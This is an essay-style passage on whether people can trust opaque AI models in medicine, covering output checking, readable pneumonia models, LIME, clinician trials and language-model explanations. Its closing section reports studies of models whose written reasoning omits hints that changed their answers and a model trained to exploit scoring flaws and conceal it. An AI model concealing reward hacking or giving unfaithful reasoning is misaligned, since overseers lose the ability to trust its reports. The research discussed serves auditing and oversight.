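Checking saves work only if it is easier than doing the task. Astronomers trained a network to find asteroid trails in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive, using examples that volunteers had found. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 (68%). Checking these candidates was much quicker than searching the whole archive, and it made the final list far more accurate than the network's own. However, the check could not reveal trails that the network had missed.

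A hospital faces the same problem with the X-ray classifier. Radiologists who reread only the images labelled "pneumonia" will catch false alarms but no missed cases. If they reread every image, the classifier may improve their accuracy but will save them no time. For black hole images, Doboszewski and Elder suggest as a compromise that once an opaque method has been shown to agree with the older ones, astronomers need only be able to check further images when they have a reason to.

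Often people can check only a sample. If the hospital uses laboratory tests to check 200 of the classifier's 10,000 diagnoses, its doctors must still rely on a test score alone for the other 9,800 patients, so how the classifier produces its outputs matters again.

Other outputs cannot be checked before someone has to act. A town that receives an aftershock forecast must decide within hours whether to keep people out of damaged buildings. It will find out whether the forecast was right too late for that decision, though the result can help it judge the next forecast. In medicine, even waiting may not show whether the output was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment, as with the tumours removed after the factory closed.

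## Whether explanations remove the reason for distrust

When nobody can check a model's output before acting on it, people can still try to find out how the model produced it. Engineers can build a model that people can read, or leave the model opaque and use a second method to explain its outputs. If a doctor distrusts a model only because it is opaque, either approach should help.

### A pneumonia model that doctors could read

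The best case for readable models comes from the mid-1990s pneumonia project that Sullivan cites as a reason to demand more evidence. Its researchers decided against neural networks after a more readable, rule-based model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did fare better in the data, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The models had no information about this extra care, so asthma itself looked protective.

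Logistic regression, which the researchers chose over the neural networks, predicted less well. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues report that on one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Like the networks, logistic regression had learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see this in the model and change the weight.

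The researchers could also have corrected the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have rated them as low-risk too.

The researchers' distrust of the networks was reasonable. The asthma rule showed that differences in treatment had distorted the data, which made other faults of the same kind more likely, and the researchers could not look for them because the networks were opaque.

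Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on data from the same project. Their model gives each of a patient's features a score and adds the scores up:

total = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

The model adds up a score for each feature and converts the total into a probability of death. A doctor can view each feature's scores as a curve. The curve for age, for example, rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. The model also has scores for ten pairs of features, which appear as coloured charts. It again rated asthma patients as low-risk, but an expert could set the asthma score to zero or redraw its graph.

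The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they could not tell from the model whether this was true. A readable model lets people see which patterns it has learned, but they need medical knowledge to judge them. Someone who didn't know about the intensive care policy might have mistaken the asthma rule for a real medical finding.

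The readable model was no less accurate than a more opaque one on this dataset. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. But the readable model's 46 features were things like age and blood pressure, which doctors already understand. The X-ray classifier's inputs are pixels, and a separate curve for each pixel would be useless to a radiologist.

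### How LIME explains an output

Explanations of image classifiers are therefore usually post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them afterwards. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a popular method called LIME. To explain why the X-ray classifier labelled an image "pneumonia", LIME would do the following:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
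2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches hidden.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "pneumonia".
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original image.
5. Find a simple formula that predicts these probabilities by adding up a number for each visible patch, using only a few patches, such as ten.
6. Highlight the patches with the largest positive numbers.

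In the fifth step, LIME looks for the formula g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies. Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, g(z) is the formula's prediction of that probability, and π(z) is the copy's weight from the fourth step.

Suppose the classifier gives the original X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia. Hiding the base of the left lung lowers this to 85%, hiding the letter in the corner lowers it to 30%, and hiding both lowers it to 25%. The formula assigns 0.60 to the letter and 0.05 to the base of the lung. A radiologist who sees the letter highlighted has good reason to doubt the output.

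LIME runs a series of experiments on the model and summarises the results, much as DeGrave and colleagues did by hand when they edited X-rays. It works with any model because it doesn't examine the network's weights, but it can reveal only what hiding patches of an image can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches explains this label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

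### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to test whether explanations help people recognise one. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled an animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's outputs. Eight were right, but the classifier had mislabelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

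The change is large, but the experiment made the fault easy to find. Snow is obviously irrelevant to an animal's species, it covers a visible part of the picture, and the students knew about misleading correlations. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so it cannot show whether explanations would have made the students distrust a good one too.

Another of their experiments did compare two classifiers, which sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was right on 94.0% of its test posts, partly because it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. The researchers had removed many such words from the second classifier's training data, and its test accuracy was 88.6%. On websites about the same two subjects, however, the first was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%. Most of the participants, who were not experts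 in machine learning, picked the second as the better classifier after seeing which words mattered to each. In this case, explanations gave people evidence that the test scores, which favored the first classifier, did not.

Explanations have also exposed faults that nobody planted. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that used a large hospital database to predict deaths in intensive care. A closer look revealed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of death. Families and staff presumably call a priest when they already expect the patient to die, so the model would become less accurate if the custom changed.

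### What explanations leave out

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything a model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model, because they do not know when the explanation is wrong.

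This conclusion is too strong. A doctor can learn a good deal from a source that is wrong one time in ten. A bad explanation of a model fails to remove any doubt she already had, but it is not evidence that the model itself makes mistakes.

Rudin's other, better argument is that an explanation can predict a model's outputs almost perfectly and still identify the wrong features, as in Peters's example of a program that gives age as the reason when the model used ethnicity. Rudin thinks ProPublica made the reverse mistake when it approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal record.

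LIME is less open to this objection than programs that imitate a model's outputs, because it changes the model's inputs. But hiding patches of a photograph creates an image unlike any real photograph, and the network's response may depend on how the patches were hidden. *LIMEtree* (2020) reports that LIME's explanation for a husky photograph changed when the patches were covered with solid black. The network and the photograph were the same, so the difference came from the method.

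Many explanations of medical images are heat maps, which colour the areas that mattered most to the output. They show where those areas are but not what about them mattered, which Holm calls an interpretability gap. If the base of the left lung is red, the classifier may have responded to fluid, a drainage tube or the texture that one scanner produces. A radiologist will probably assume that it responded to whatever she finds significant there. In Rudin's example, the heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

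Rudin proposes building readable models for high-stakes work instead of explaining opaque ones. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy, at least when the features are meaningful, and the pneumonia model is evidence for her view. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also finds readable models more promising for medicine than either post hoc explanation or reliabilism. Rudin admits that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but she thinks engineers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy.

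### Useful simplifications

Defenders of post hoc explanation reply that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another, yet it helps people understand real gases. Holm argues that a simplified account of a model can genuinely explain it in the same way, if it lets people draw correct causal conclusions for some purpose. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and suggests no longer requiring explanations of opaque models to be true. He uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "felicitous falsehoods" for idealisations that people need in order to understand the world.

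The reply answers the claim that every simplification is misleading, but it does not establish that LIME or a heat map is a good simplification. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressures and low temperatures because they have compared it with real gases. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that researchers usually have nothing to compare an explanation of a neural network with. If they already knew what the network responded to, they would not need the explanation. Holm agrees that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of well-tested scientific models.

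### Who explains the explainer

Durán and Jongsma argue that explaining an opaque model can lead to a regress. The program that explains the model is itself an algorithm, and people need a reason to trust it. If that reason has to be another explanation, they need a third program to explain the second, and so on. Rudin makes a related practical complaint that engineers then have two models to troubleshoot.

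The regress stops if there is some other reason to trust the explaining program, such as its passing tests. Ribeiro and colleagues tested one such program, LIME, on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews. They had trained each classifier to use at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. Computational reliabilists, including Durán and Jongsma, should accept evidence of this kind. But good results on readable classifiers are only indirect evidence that LIME works on a large network.

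Schuster and Boge propose two further checks that do not require knowing the right answer. A single method should give consistent explanations when irrelevant details change, and different methods should agree with one another. LIME seems to fail the first check, because its explanations are sensitive to the masking colour. Agreement between methods is not enough on its own, because several methods can share a fault and agree on a wrong explanation.

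These checks matter because an explanation reduces doubt only if it would probably have looked different had something been wrong. Suppose the doctor who thinks there is a 30% chance that the X-ray classifier relies on the letter sees a heat map that highlights the lungs. If the heat map method is unreliable, and highlights the lungs for 95% of sound classifiers but also for 60% of those that use a shortcut, her estimate should fall only to about 21%. If it highlighted the lungs for just 5% of the classifiers that use a shortcut, her estimate should fall to about 2%.

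### Whether people catch more errors

A faithful explanation must also be one that people can use. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment when a model recommends another. She sees that the model took the patient's ethnicity into account, looks into it and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. In a different case, she might find that the model had linked a condition to ethnicity by mistake, and overrule it. Lim and colleagues limit their argument to readable models and to explanations that match a model very closely, and they leave open whether such explanations are possible for the most useful opaque models.

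Experiments suggest that people often miss a model's errors even when they can see its whole formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some participants could see the model's formula, which used either two features or eight.

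Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the formula showed why the price was too high.

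Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. When the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. A warning about the input helped more than access to the whole model. But the participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed the odd layout without a warning.

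A randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states was closer to the radiologist's situation. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with image-based explanations. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

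The explanations seemed to recover 2.3 of the lost points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may still help against a biased model, but in this trial they left most of the harm in place, so a hospital could not rely on them to protect patients from a model's shortcut.

Other results are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no advice, but only slightly better than people given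 the advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Averages can hide cases where explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions a study where explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and offers a reason for the mixed results. Explanations reliably helped people detect fake hotel reviews, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little to what people already knew about the right answer. Most readers can tell an enthusiastic review from an angry one without highlighted words, but few know which words are typical of fake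 reviews.

These trials tested explanations that people see while they judge single cases. The pneumonia researchers and the participants in the newsgroup experiment were instead deciding whether to use a model at all. They could study it without the time pressure of a live case, and one discovery could affect every later output. The trials' disappointing results are therefore weaker evidence against using explanations to inspect a model before anyone relies on it.

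### Language models that give reasons

Language models can explain their answers in words, which seems to supply what heat maps leave out. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no help, and others received advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

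When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the standard answer. These figures do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. The advantage remained in one analysis that adjusted for this, but not in another that kept only cases where the advice was equally good in every group.

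Even persuasive reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had produced it.

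Researchers can sometimes find what actually caused a model's answer by studying the network itself. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the network combined the two. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the last digits and carrying the one. Because the answer was correct and the explanation was a valid way to reach it, nobody could have discovered from these alone that the explanation did not describe the computation.

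A stated reason that did not cause a model's answer can still support the answer if somebody checks the reason, as with people in the choice-blindness experiments. A radiologist who reads that an X-ray shows fluid in the left lung can look for the fluid, but she cannot rule out from the explanation that the model relied on the letter in the corner. Even incomplete written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model, because it sometimes reveals a problem that the model's actions do not.

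Inspecting a network can also reveal faults that ordinary questioning misses. In another experiment from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in an automated scoring system and to avoid admitting this when asked. Four teams who did not know about the training then looked for anything wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden tendency, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. As with the husky classifier, the researchers had planted the fault. The successful teams also searched the training data, so interpretability research alone does not explain their success.

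Such methods are still far from making a large model transparent. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If an inspection had a one-in-four chance of revealing a shortcut when there was one, and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the doctor's suspicion only from 30% to about 24%.
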